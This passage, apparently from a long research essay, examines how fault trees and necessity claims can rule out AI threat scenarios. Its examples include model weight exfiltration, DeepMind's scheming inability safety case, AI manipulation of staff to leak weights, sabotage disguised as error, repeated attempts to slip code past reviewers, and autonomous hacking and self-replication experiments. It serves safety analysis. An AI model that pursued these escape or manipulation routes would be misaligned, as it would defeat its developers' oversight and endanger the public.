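An AND gate joins the six conditions, so each is necessary within the tree. Further down, OR gates allow alternatives. For example, the seed AI could have a new design or be an emulation of a whole human brain. Emulation requires scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scan into digital form, and running the simulation. Brain scanning is therefore only an INUS condition. Proof that nobody could scan a brain well enough would rule out emulation but not a new design.

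Barrett and Baum put catch-all branches marked "other" under several of the OR gates, for routes that nobody has identified. This is candid, but it makes it harder to rule anything out. Even if a researcher showed that every named type of seed AI is impossible, an unnamed type might still be possible, and no test exists for an unspecified design. The six conditions at the top remain necessary, since every kind of seed AI, named or not, falls under the second.

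Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to use in some parts of the tree, including the part that covers measures to keep the AI's goals safe. Designers could build safety measures into the seed AI before it starts improving itself, and trainers could take further measures while it improves. If either kind alone would keep the goals safe, both must fail before the goals become unsafe, and the gate is AND. If safety requires both kinds, one failure is enough, and the gate is OR. Barrett and Baum labelled this gate "AND/OR?" and suggested working through each version, perhaps with a probability for each. Failure of the built-in measures is a necessary condition for unsafe goals under AND, but not under OR.

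Writers can also choose the wrong gate by accident. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but their next sentence requires both. Touzet and colleagues have a similar problem in their tree for an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches are: AI generates convincing fake media AND human overseers fail to detect it OR AI targets persuadable voters OR a platform's algorithms amplify the content. Without brackets, this has at least two readings. If the fakes must combine with any one of the other three, then generating them is necessary. If the AND joins only the fakes and the failed oversight, no branch is necessary, and amplification by a platform would destabilise an election even without fakes. Anyone who writes out the formula with brackets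 will notice the ambiguity.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the values too uncertain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) try to supply probabilities for cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, drawing on fault trees and related methods. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They first make these estimates for attackers with little or no AI, then ask experts how a model with given test scores would change them, and finally combine the estimates in a computer simulation.

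Every step in such a model is necessary for its scenario, because the attack fails if any step fails. Alternative routes appear as separate scenarios, each with its own model, so a finding that AI cannot help with one step limits only that scenario, and the analyst still has to check the others. Murray and colleagues select representative combinations of attacker, target and method, and they do not claim that the approach works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

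### Branches that nobody has drawn

Critics doubt that methods from nuclear power and aviation suit AI. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer judges that traditional risk assessment methods "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from such systems, published the essay. The engineer points out that safety engineers usually have years of failure records and detailed causal models, while AI companies have benchmarks. This difference is a strong objection to precise probabilities but a weaker one to the tree's logic. Ruling out a scenario because a necessary component is absent does not require a failure rate, although it does require a complete tree.

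It is hard to make a fault tree complete. Jackson and colleagues observe that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, an assumption that general-purpose AI does not meet. They warn that if a model of AI risk covers only some of the possible scenarios, its total risk estimate may be only a lower bound. Mackie's formula has the same limitation, since "ABC or DEF or GHI" is a necessary condition for the fire only if it lists every group of causes that could produce one.

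The 30-day tree shows how a missing branch can make an estimate too low. Cloud companies sometimes give new customers free computing credits, and a copy that obtained enough of these would need no money, no break-in and no accomplice. If the analyst overlooks this branch and tests show that M, H and A are all absent, the tree gives a probability of zero. If the branch has a probability of 0.1, the true figure is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. W and K are still necessary, because the new branch joins the tree below them, at the gate for computing power. Missing a branch that bypassed W would be more serious, because W would then not be necessary at all, so researchers have to search for such branches before they can rely on a necessity claim.

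In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems "can actively generate novel failure paths" that standard diagrams do not include. They compare modelling AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. They nonetheless keep the classical approach and adapt it. Their assessors work systematically through the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace pathways forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the system. They also estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands instead of exact figures, and record their assumptions. The systematic search makes them less likely to miss a failure path, but no search method can guarantee a complete list.

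### Opponents who change their plans

When one route is blocked, an attacker looks for another, and a capable AI system might too. Mechanical faults, such as a worn valve, don't adapt to repairs in this way. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models are snapshots of a likely attack against a fixed defence, although in practice both sides keep adjusting.

Adaptation first makes the probabilities unreliable. In the 30-day tree, removing M cut the probability of the top event from 0.0622 to 0.037, assuming everything else stayed the same. If the opponent responded to the loss of money by trying harder to break into computers, and this raised H from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability would be 0.051, and more than half of the apparent benefit would be gone. When W is absent, no such shift helps the opponent, because extra computing power is useless without the weights. A necessary component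 is therefore a firmer basis for a rule-out than a merely important one, as long as the opponent cannot invent a route that avoids it.

Analysts can build adaptation into a model by dividing it into time steps, adding the defenders' responses, or simulating attackers and defenders as separate agents. They can also keep the tree simple and redraw it often. Jackson and colleagues caution that the more elaborate models need many more estimates, and they report that participants in their workshop doubted whether an under-resourced field could keep up with new risks.

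### Components with a common cause

Wisakanto and colleagues also object that nobody can divide a neural network into parts the way engineers divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers. A fault tree of a threat scenario partly avoids this problem because it divides up the events and capabilities that the harm would involve, rather than the network itself. But capabilities on separate branches may depend on the same thing inside the model. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

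Treating such components as independent can give badly wrong answers. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are really the same event, with a probability of 0.1. The gate's true probability is 0.1, but multiplying the inputs gives 0.01. In the 30-day tree, skill at breaking into computers might both get the weights out and provide somewhere to run them, which would link W and H. Five components form ten pairs and ten components form 45, so modelling every link soon becomes impractical.

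Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a simple way to model a common cause that analysts can identify. If a part and its spare come from the same factory, a manufacturing defect could disable both, so the analyst adds the defect as a basic event and connects it to each part through an OR gate. A shared requirement needs an AND gate instead, and such a requirement can strengthen a rule-out. If renting computers, breaking into them and recruiting an accomplice all required the model to carry out a plan for days without supervision, that ability would belong to every minimal cut set, even though no single source of computing power does.

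When the links are matters of degree, many researchers use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events feeding into it. An analyst can convert any standard fault tree into a Bayesian network by turning each gate into a table of zeros and ones. The analyst can then change some of those values to intermediate ones, or let the probability of one component depend on another. But if the table for the top event gives it even a small probability without W, W is no longer strictly necessary. Its absence makes the scenario improbable instead of impossible, and the researcher has to decide whether the scenario is improbable enough to disregard. The tables also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and there is little data to fill them.

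### Causes that run in circles

A fault tree runs in one direction, from causes up to the top event, but some AI scenarios contain loops. A copy that is already running might earn money, rent more computers with it, and use them to make itself harder to shut down, so that success at one stage provides part of what the next stage requires. Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops either. An analyst can represent a loop by giving each period its own set of events, so that money in the second week depends on whether the copy was running in the first.

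In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), as Touzet and colleagues describe it, analysts model a system as feedback loops between controllers and the processes they control, then look for control actions that would be unsafe. In their example, an automated checker at an AI company approves a disguised request for a biology lab protocol while the human override is delayed. A fault tree built around broken parts could miss this, because the danger comes from how the checker, the request and the delay interact. Touzet and colleagues cite the engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that safety is a property of a whole system, so nobody can establish it by examining components one at a time.

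That argument applies directly to rule-outs, which examine components one at a time, but it is strongest against claims that a system is safe because each part works. A rule-out claims only that one scenario cannot proceed without one component, and if that component really is necessary, interactions among the others do not change this. STPA produces a list of unsafe control actions rather than minimal cut sets, so it cannot show by itself which components are necessary. However, each unsafe action it finds may be a branch missing from the fault tree.

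Researchers have not agreed on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. Touzet and colleagues recommend laying out the routes with fault trees or similar methods, then using Bayesian networks to quantify them. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop expected to need several models of the same risk, built on different assumptions. Comparing such models can help check a necessity claim. If a second team draws its own tree and finds a minimal cut set without the component, at least one of the two trees is wrong, and the teams need to find out which before they rule out the scenario.

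## Checking whether a component is really necessary

A component is not necessary if it has a substitute, which is anything that can take its place and still let the scenario happen. In a fault tree, a substitute creates a minimal cut set that leaves the component out, which makes the component at most an INUS condition. Analysts can easily miss substitutes if they picture one way for the harm to happen and then list what it requires. For example, someone imagining a burglary may decide that the burglar must be able to pick the lock, and forget that the owner keeps a key under the mat.

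### What can take a component's place

A model can make up for a weakness in one capability with strength in another. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) examine how a model might manipulate staff at the company that built it. They point out that a model with little capacity for long-range planning, which seems necessary for such manipulation, might still succeed in a short exchange if it had a sophisticated grasp of what other people think. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of a Google DeepMind safety argument, gives another example, in which code too advanced for human reviewers to understand could get past them even if the model did little to hide what it was doing.

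A human helper can also supply a capability the model lacks. Dassanayake and colleagues describe employees who copy a model's weights to an outside server because the model has bribed, blackmailed or persuaded them. The model then needs influence over one person instead of skill at defeating computer security. If an employee leaks the weights for private reasons, the model needs neither the influence nor the skill.

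Specialist software and second models are substitutes too. Programs that design proteins, for example, generally take expertise to run. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven leading language models on choosing and running such programs. Many of the models scored around 80% on questions about which program suited a given function. The models did worse on realistic scenarios and operated the two programs in the study with mixed reliability. When the combination works, the language model replaces a person's expertise, and the program supplies a design ability that the language model may lack. A test of the language model alone would not measure what the two can do together.

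Testers may check whether a model can work out facts about its surroundings, but the model doesn't have to infer those facts if a user supplies them in the prompt. DeepMind's reviewers give the example of an employee who shows a model internal security documents or a description of the company's network.

A model can make up for a lack of skill by making many attempts, but this works well only if failed attempts have few consequences. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that gets a harmful change past code reviewers once in a thousand tries is not good at it, yet over a thousand tries it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument expect large amounts of AI-written code to make this easier, because people will look less closely at each change. But if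 each attempt also has a 1% chance of exposing the model and ending its access, its chance of succeeding before exposure is only about 9%.

Intent may not be a necessary component, because ordinary error can cause the same harm. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer lets a coding model change the settings of a system close to live operation. The change passes the automated checks and a colleague approves it, but under normal traffic the new settings cause a chain of failures that takes down payment processors, airlines and healthcare systems. The model must be able to write and modify code, but it does not need a hidden aim, so evidence that it has none would not rule out this scenario.

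### A leak in the 30-day scenario

Overlooking a human substitute can make an estimate too low, as in the 30-day scenario. The earlier calculation used a probability of 0.2 that a copy of the weights exists outside the developer's systems. Suppose this figure covers only copying by the model, and that a person may also leak the weights, with an independent probability of 0.05. The probability of at least one of these is 1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 0.24. Multiplying by 0.5 for staying in operation and 0.622 for computing power gives 0.0746, or about 7.5%.

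If tests then show that the model cannot copy its weights, the probability falls to 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.622 = 0.0156, or about 1.6%. This removes almost four-fifths of the risk, but it rules out the scenario only if the developer can justify disregarding a risk of 1.6%. In their own example, Dassanayake and colleagues treat "the model will not copy out its own weights" as one part of a larger claim that the weights will not get out by any means.

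The calculation also assumes that the model does not affect the probability of a leak. If the model could persuade an employee to leak, raising that probability from 0.05 to 0.1, the remaining risk would double to 3.1%. Testers who had examined only the model's technical skills would miss this increase.

### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

Google DeepMind published a safety case in May 2025 that depended heavily on a necessity claim. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and it applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in use inside the company. Six outside reviewers, with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and AI evaluation, spent about a day a week on it for three months. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* presents the argument, it has two premises:

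1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of them.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm.

The second premise rests on tests, which the reviewers graded on a five-category scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that the model lacks the particular kinds of stealth and situational awareness in DeepMind's tests, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file, so a model could fail all nine for a single reason. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support. They considered expressing the strength of the evidence as likelihood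 ratios but gave no figures, because the inputs would have been highly subjective.

Even perfect tests would not support the first premise. The reviewers looked for routes to harm that need only one of the two capabilities. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could cause severe harm if its prompt contained the relevant information. A model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight, or act openly if the people around it approved of its actions. If either capability can be enough, they are joined by an OR gate instead of an AND gate, and a developer has to show that the model lacks both. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind make this argument.

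In three scenarios that begin with an employee's mistake, the reviewers list stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary. In one of them, a safety researcher tests a model in an environment that accidentally gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The model needs skill in cybersecurity and long-range planning, but it has nobody to evade. The reviewers rate all three scenarios as moderately plausible without further security measures. These ratings are a small group's untested judgements. They are enough to show that DeepMind had not established its first premise, but not that the model is dangerous.

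The reviewers also checked the two works that DeepMind cited for the first premise, where it described the need for situational awareness as expert consensus. One, a 2022 report by Cotra, supports the view that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness, but does not establish how much. The other, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, also discusses failures that require no situational awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in how its training rewards it. The reviewers concluded that the two works support at most a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

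DeepMind argued for the stealth requirement by comparing models with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as they are. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found neither and regard the comparison as an intuitive analogy. DeepMind itself had listed several reasons the comparison might fail, including that models act faster than people and that companies may supervise them less closely to save money.

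The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it deployed the model or had published it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard of a deployment decision and said its gaps are typical of the field. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument openly enough for outsiders to criticize.

### Whether accidents are fair counter-examples

The reviewers challenged the stealth requirement with two accidents. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody at either company was hiding anything, but in both cases one bad change went through a privileged channel and the usual controls failed to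 stop it.

DeepMind's claim comes in two versions, and the accidents count differently against each. The broader version, shown in the diagram of the argument, is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". According to the reviewers, DeepMind chose this wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The reviewers set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike outage is a fair counter-example to DeepMind's assumption, since it caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone, but Knight Capital is a poor one because the firm lost less than $500 million.

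In most of its text, DeepMind makes the narrower claim that the model could not cause severe harm *by scheming*. An accident is not scheming, so it cannot directly refute this claim, but it can weaken the reasoning behind it. Reviewers who let a careless change through might also let through sabotage disguised as a mistake, and that disguise may take far less than top human-level stealth.

This is a serious objection, but accidents don't settle how hard such sabotage would be. Companies install vast numbers of updates, very few of which cause a disaster, and nobody chose CrowdStrike's faulty update for its effects. A scheming model would have to find a change that would do severe damage but look ordinary, and it might not get many chances. The difficulty also depends on the model's goal. The CrowdStrike fault was obvious as soon as computers began to crash, which wouldn't matter if the model's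 only goal was to do damage. But if its goal required it to keep operating for months, it would have to stay hidden throughout, and neither accident shows how hard that would be.

Cases of deliberate concealment are better evidence about stealth. In an appendix, the reviewers name one possible case, the French bank Société Générale, which in January 2008 disclosed losses of about €4.9 billion from positions that a trader had hidden from its controls. This counts against DeepMind's necessity claim only if the trader lacked "top human-level" stealth, a term that DeepMind did not define precisely. Under a loose enough definition, anyone who deceives an employer for long enough could qualify, which would make the claim circular.

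### Hands-on skill as a barrier to biological weapons

Biosecurity researchers disagree about an older necessity claim, that nobody can make a biological weapon without hands-on laboratory skill. They call such skill tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If the claim is true, a chatbot can give a beginner only limited help, because it mainly supplies words.

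The claim that an attacker needs hands-on practice is easily confused with the safer claim that someone must do physical work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) observes that access to information is only one part of the chain, and that no harm can follow until someone physically tests and releases something. Every route does involve physical work, but this doesn't show that the person doing it must have practised beforehand or must be the attacker. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, noted that laboratory automation and outsourcing might remove today's practical bottlenecks.

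In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments give tacit knowledge too much weight. An earlier version, from June 2025, said more bluntly that assessments "mistakenly assume" that developing biological weapons requires it. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist with no formal expertise who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive in 2011. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus.

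Neither piece of evidence is a direct counter-example. The Norwegian case shows that difficult technical work doesn't always require formal training, but the man involved made explosives, and working with living organisms may demand more practice. The conversations show that models can describe the steps. Researchers have to test beginners in a laboratory to find out whether they can follow those descriptions.

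*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot that compared people who had AI and the internet with people who had the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The graders did not know who had used AI.

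*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar comparison done entirely on computers. The two studies gave very different impressions of how much AI helps.

| Study | Measure | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Laboratory trial | Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
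| Computer study | Overall accuracy | Over 17% | About 5% |
| Computer study | Score on a virology test | 0.277 | 0.051 |

The total in the first row matters more for the necessity claim than the difference between the groups. Nine beginners completed the core tasks, five of them without AI, so previous hands-on experience is not strictly necessary for those tasks. It clearly helps, since 144 people did not complete them. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected more people to succeed, predicting rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for people without tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it.

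The nine successes are limited counter-examples. The participants had eight weeks to practise, so the trial counts only against the need for skill at the outset, and an attacker may still need to acquire it by the end. The organisers also provided a fully equipped laboratory, treated the tasks as separate exercises, and simplified some of them. An attacker would have to obtain materials and carry a whole project through, which nobody in the trial had to do.

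The difference between the groups is harder to interpret because, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

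Some commentators took the small difference as confirmation that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this by reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting any bench work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so most of them seemed to have failed for lack of manual skill. The notebooks showed that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked.

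The success rate in the lab may therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, compared with 12 out of 56, or 21%, on the original count. The higher figure may overstate how well beginners in general would do, because people who chose correctly were perhaps more capable to begin with. Even so, bad advice from models accounted for a good part of the apparent skill barrier, and that part lasts only until someone releases a better model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

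Part of the dispute is about what "tacit knowledge" includes. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) separate routine laboratory skills, which they estimate people can learn in days to months, from the expert judgement needed to diagnose unfamiliar failures, which takes years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only the routine skills. If they are right, expert judgement is a barrier on the harder routes but is not necessary for the harm, and beginners can learn any routine skills that are necessary. Their evidence is largely their own experience and the large numbers of students and amateurs who do laboratory work. Many of those people had teachers, so the numbers are a weaker guide to what someone could learn alone and in secret.

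The claim that nobody can do this without previous laboratory experience is weak as a claim of strict necessity. It is still useful as a claim about probability, because most beginners in the trial failed even with good facilities. A safety case that relies on it should state how much inexperience lowers the risk, rather than assume that inexperience rules out success.

### Direct and indirect inability arguments

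Dassanayake and colleagues distinguish two ways to argue that a model can't do something harmful. Testers can argue directly, by showing that the model fails at the whole task in a realistic imitation of its working environment, or indirectly, by showing that it lacks a sub-capability the task requires. For manipulation, the suggested sub-capabilities are situational awareness, strategic planning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want). DeepMind's argument about scheming was indirect.

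Dassanayake and colleagues rank indirect arguments below direct ones because an indirect argument also assumes that the list of sub-capabilities covers every mechanism the model might use. A direct test doesn't depend on such a list. If a model has an unexpected way to manipulate people, it can use that method in the test, and the testers will see the result even if they don't understand how it happened. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore advise developers to use direct arguments where they can and add indirect ones where necessary. They also want the pass marks in indirect arguments set conservatively, because a model's strengths may compensate for its weaknesses and the model may improve after release.

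Direct tests take a lot of work, however. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that one sufficient result would be 99% confidence that the model succeeds at each task less than 0.1% of the time. That would take about 4,600 independent attempts at each task without a single success, and realistic tests of manipulation require human participants. At the time of their paper, nobody had tested a model's ability to manipulate people into, say, disabling oversight or handing over its weights.

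An indirect argument can also cover more situations than a direct test, an advantage that a general ranking of the two can obscure. If a component really is necessary, its absence blocks every version of the attack, including versions no tester thought to stage. A direct test gives evidence only about the situations tested and similar ones. Which argument is stronger in a particular case depends on how well the developer has defended the necessity claim.

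### Checking a necessity claim

The easiest check is to search history for people who caused the harm, or something close to it, without the component. For stealth, this means looking for careless or clumsy people who did great damage. For laboratory skill, it means looking for untrained people who completed difficult technical projects. Before counting a case as evidence that the component is unnecessary, the researcher has to confirm that the outcome matches the scenario and that the person lacked the component. Finding no cases is weak evidence that the component is necessary if few people have tried. Past attackers were also all human, so they couldn't work at a model's speed or run thousands of copies of themselves.

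The next check is to have a team try to reach the scenario's outcome on paper, assuming that the component is absent. DeepMind's reviewers did something similar when they built their own pathways and sorted the capabilities in each into necessary and helpful. Following Nancy Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards its own argument. They also recommend that team members work alone before discussing their ideas, so that they don't all follow the first suggestion. The team can work through the six kinds of substitute, asking whether another ability, a helper, a tool, supplied information, repeated attempts or a mistake could replace the component. If the developer has published its own routes, as Anthropic has with its eight pathways, the team can compare them with its own. If any routes survive, the easiest is usually the one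 to test.

A team working on paper can find only the routes that somebody imagines. A necessity claim is stronger if it rests on a limit that applies to every route, including those nobody has imagined. In the 30-day scenario, for example, the weights have to leave the developer's systems. This follows from how the scenario is defined, so we don't need a list of routes to establish it. An imitation trained on the model's answers might be just as dangerous, but it would not be an exception, because it would not be a copy of the model.

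Limits of this kind seldom concern what a model can do. The weights have to leave the developer's network, but a person can take them. In biology, someone has to do physical work, but the attacker doesn't need to be experienced. A developer who finds a binding limit will often have to enforce it, for example by restricting how much data can leave its network. The developer is then making a control argument and has to show that the restriction works. An inability argument ideally rests on a limit that applies to the model itself on every route, but the cases of stealth and laboratory skill suggest that such limits are hard to find.

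Unless a binding limit has closed off every alternative, the last step is to allow explicitly for routes that nobody has listed. Comparing the lists of two teams that worked separately gives a rough idea of how many routes are missing. Suppose one team lists eight routes and another lists six, with four in common. The second team found half of the first team's routes, so it appears to find about half of all routes. Its six routes therefore imply a total of about twelve. The teams listed ten between them, so about two are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the obvious routes and miss the obscure ones.

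The size of the allowance remains a matter of judgement, because a count of missing routes doesn't give their probability. In the 30-day scenario, a developer might allow 0.02 for unlisted ways of getting the weights out. If the model can't copy the weights, the probability that they get out is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 0.069. The risk of the whole scenario is then 0.069 × 0.5 × 0.622, or about 2.1%, compared with 1.6% without the allowance. If the developer later also prevented every leak by a person, the estimated risk would be about 0.6% with the allowance and zero without it.

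## Choosing a test whose failure rules something out

Once researchers have good reason to think a component is necessary, they need a test that can show a model lacks it. Testing for the component directly is often too dangerous or costly. For example, nobody can safely ask a model to break into a working power station. Researchers instead use a proxy task, which is a test task that stands in for the real capability.

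### How hard the task should be

A rule-out that uses a proxy task has three premises:

1. The scenario requires the component.
2. The component requires the ability to pass the task.
3. The model cannot pass the task.

If a threat scenario requires a component, and any model with that component would pass a given test, then a model that fails the test lacks the component and cannot carry out the scenario. The second premise holds only if the test task is no harder than what the model would have to do in the real scenario, because a dangerous model can fail a harder task.

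Suppose testers want to know whether a model could copy its own weights out of its developer's network. They might ask it to move a file as large as its weights between two unguarded test machines, with the passwords supplied. A model that can't do this has little chance of getting its weights past real security. But if they give it only ten minutes and a network more secure than the developer's own, they learn almost nothing from a failure, because in a real attempt the model might have a week and face weaker security.

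To show that a model has a component, testers need a task at least as hard as the real thing.

| Task compared with the real component | If the model fails | If the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | It lacks the component | Inconclusive |
| Harder | Inconclusive | It has the component |

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines proxy tasks as feasible tasks on which performance correlates with the real capability. Correlation alone is too weak to rule a scenario out. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 20 have the component. Sixteen of those 20 pass the task, and 76 of the other 80 fail it. The correlation is strong (0.75), but four of the 80 models that fail have the component. Goemans and colleagues also require that failing the task imply that the scenario is of no concern, and a rule-out needs this stricter condition.

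A test that looks easy can still be harder than the real task in some respect, such as the time allowed, the tools provided or the number of attempts. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI-driven worm spread through an isolated test network. Individual attacks often failed, but copies of the worm kept trying difficult machines until one attack worked. A test that allowed only one attempt would have been harder than the worm's actual task.

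An easier task lets more harmless models pass, so the test rules out fewer of them. The best proxy task for ruling out models is therefore the hardest one that every model with the component would still pass.

### A template for arguing that a model can't help hackers

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template to show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Its main claim breaks down into narrower ones until test results can support them:

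1. **Objective.** The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The limit is qualitative, because Goemans and colleagues think nobody can yet reliably compare an AI system's risk with a numerical one.
2. **Risk models.** These are threat scenarios that each name an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice, who belongs to a higher tier of attacker.
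3. **Proxy tasks.** Two sets of capture-the-flag challenges stand in for the real attack, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. The pass marks come from how well people in each tier do without the model.
4. **Evaluation settings.** The model may work alone, work with some human oversight, or assist people in an experiment. The developer has to show that the results stay below the apprentice's level in every setting that matters for the scenario.

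Goemans and colleagues include a test of the model alone, even though the scenario is about helping a person. They do so because a skilled attacker could build an automated agent around the model, and the agent might achieve more than the attacker could by chatting with it.

Each step from a wider claim to a narrower one also needs a side-claim that the second is good enough to support the first. The developer has to defend the choice of scenarios, tasks, pass marks and settings, as well as the claim that the testers drew out the model's full ability.

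A pass mark will be too high if the apprentices who set it were unusually good, and a model that could help real attackers might then fall below it. Unusually poor apprentices would set the mark too low, which produces false alarms but no false reassurance. In the experiments with people, the model will look less useful than it is if volunteers try less hard than real attackers would. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure could lead testers to choose tasks the model does badly on. The simplest way to do that is to choose harder tasks, so an outside reviewer should ask first whether the tasks are too hard.

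The worked example also leaves unclear whether the attack needs the model's help with both discovery and exploitation. Goemans and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as discovery "and" exploitation in one place and discovery "or" exploitation in another. If the attack needs help with both, it is ruled out if the model fails either set of challenges. If help with one is enough, perhaps because the attacker can buy the other skill, the attack is ruled out only if the model fails both sets.

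### Starting with the easiest route

With five kinds of attacker, four methods and three kinds of target, a developer would have 60 scenarios to test. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if the system can't enable even these, it is unlikely to pose a serious concern in the others.

This shortcut also requires that the developer has found the easiest scenario and that any model capable of a harder scenario is capable of the easiest one. The template has a side-claim for the choice of scenarios, which a developer can support with threat modelling by outside experts. Goemans and colleagues point out that governments keep some attack methods secret, so even a careful developer may overlook an easy scenario. The template has no separate side-claim that scenarios have the same order of difficulty for every model.

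Someone who can do an expert's work can usually do an apprentice's, but models are less predictable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best models' average success at 50% on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, meaning those for someone with less than a year's experience. In the same year, AISI tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks, which typically call for more than ten years' experience. Since success on some expert tasks came while the best models still failed apprentice tasks about half the time, failing a few easy tasks was poor evidence that a model would fail every hard one.

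A clearer reversal appears in an experiment by Palisade Research, in which models tried to break into a vulnerable test server and install a working copy of a model there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report results for two small models from the same family, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

| Model | Gained full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
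|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

The model that was better at hacking was worse at replicating itself, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale of ability. A developer who ranked them by hacking skill would have worried about the wrong one. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since Air and colleagues attribute many of the late failures to timeouts and limits on how much text a model can hold at once.

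It also matters who receives the help. A model whose advice is half wrong may be useless to a beginner, who can't tell which half is wrong, but still save an expert weeks of work. The template's example has a technical non-expert attacking critical infrastructure, which can be well defended, so it may not be the easiest scenario for a model to enable.

The easiest-route method is still a sensible way to begin, but one failure should not be used to rule out all 60 scenarios. A developer can test several routes that are easy for different reasons, such as one that needs little technical skill and another that needs little planning. If the model fails an easy route and passes one ranked as harder, the assumed order of difficulty is wrong for that model, and its failures on easy routes no longer rule out the other routes.

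### Attacks that nobody can list

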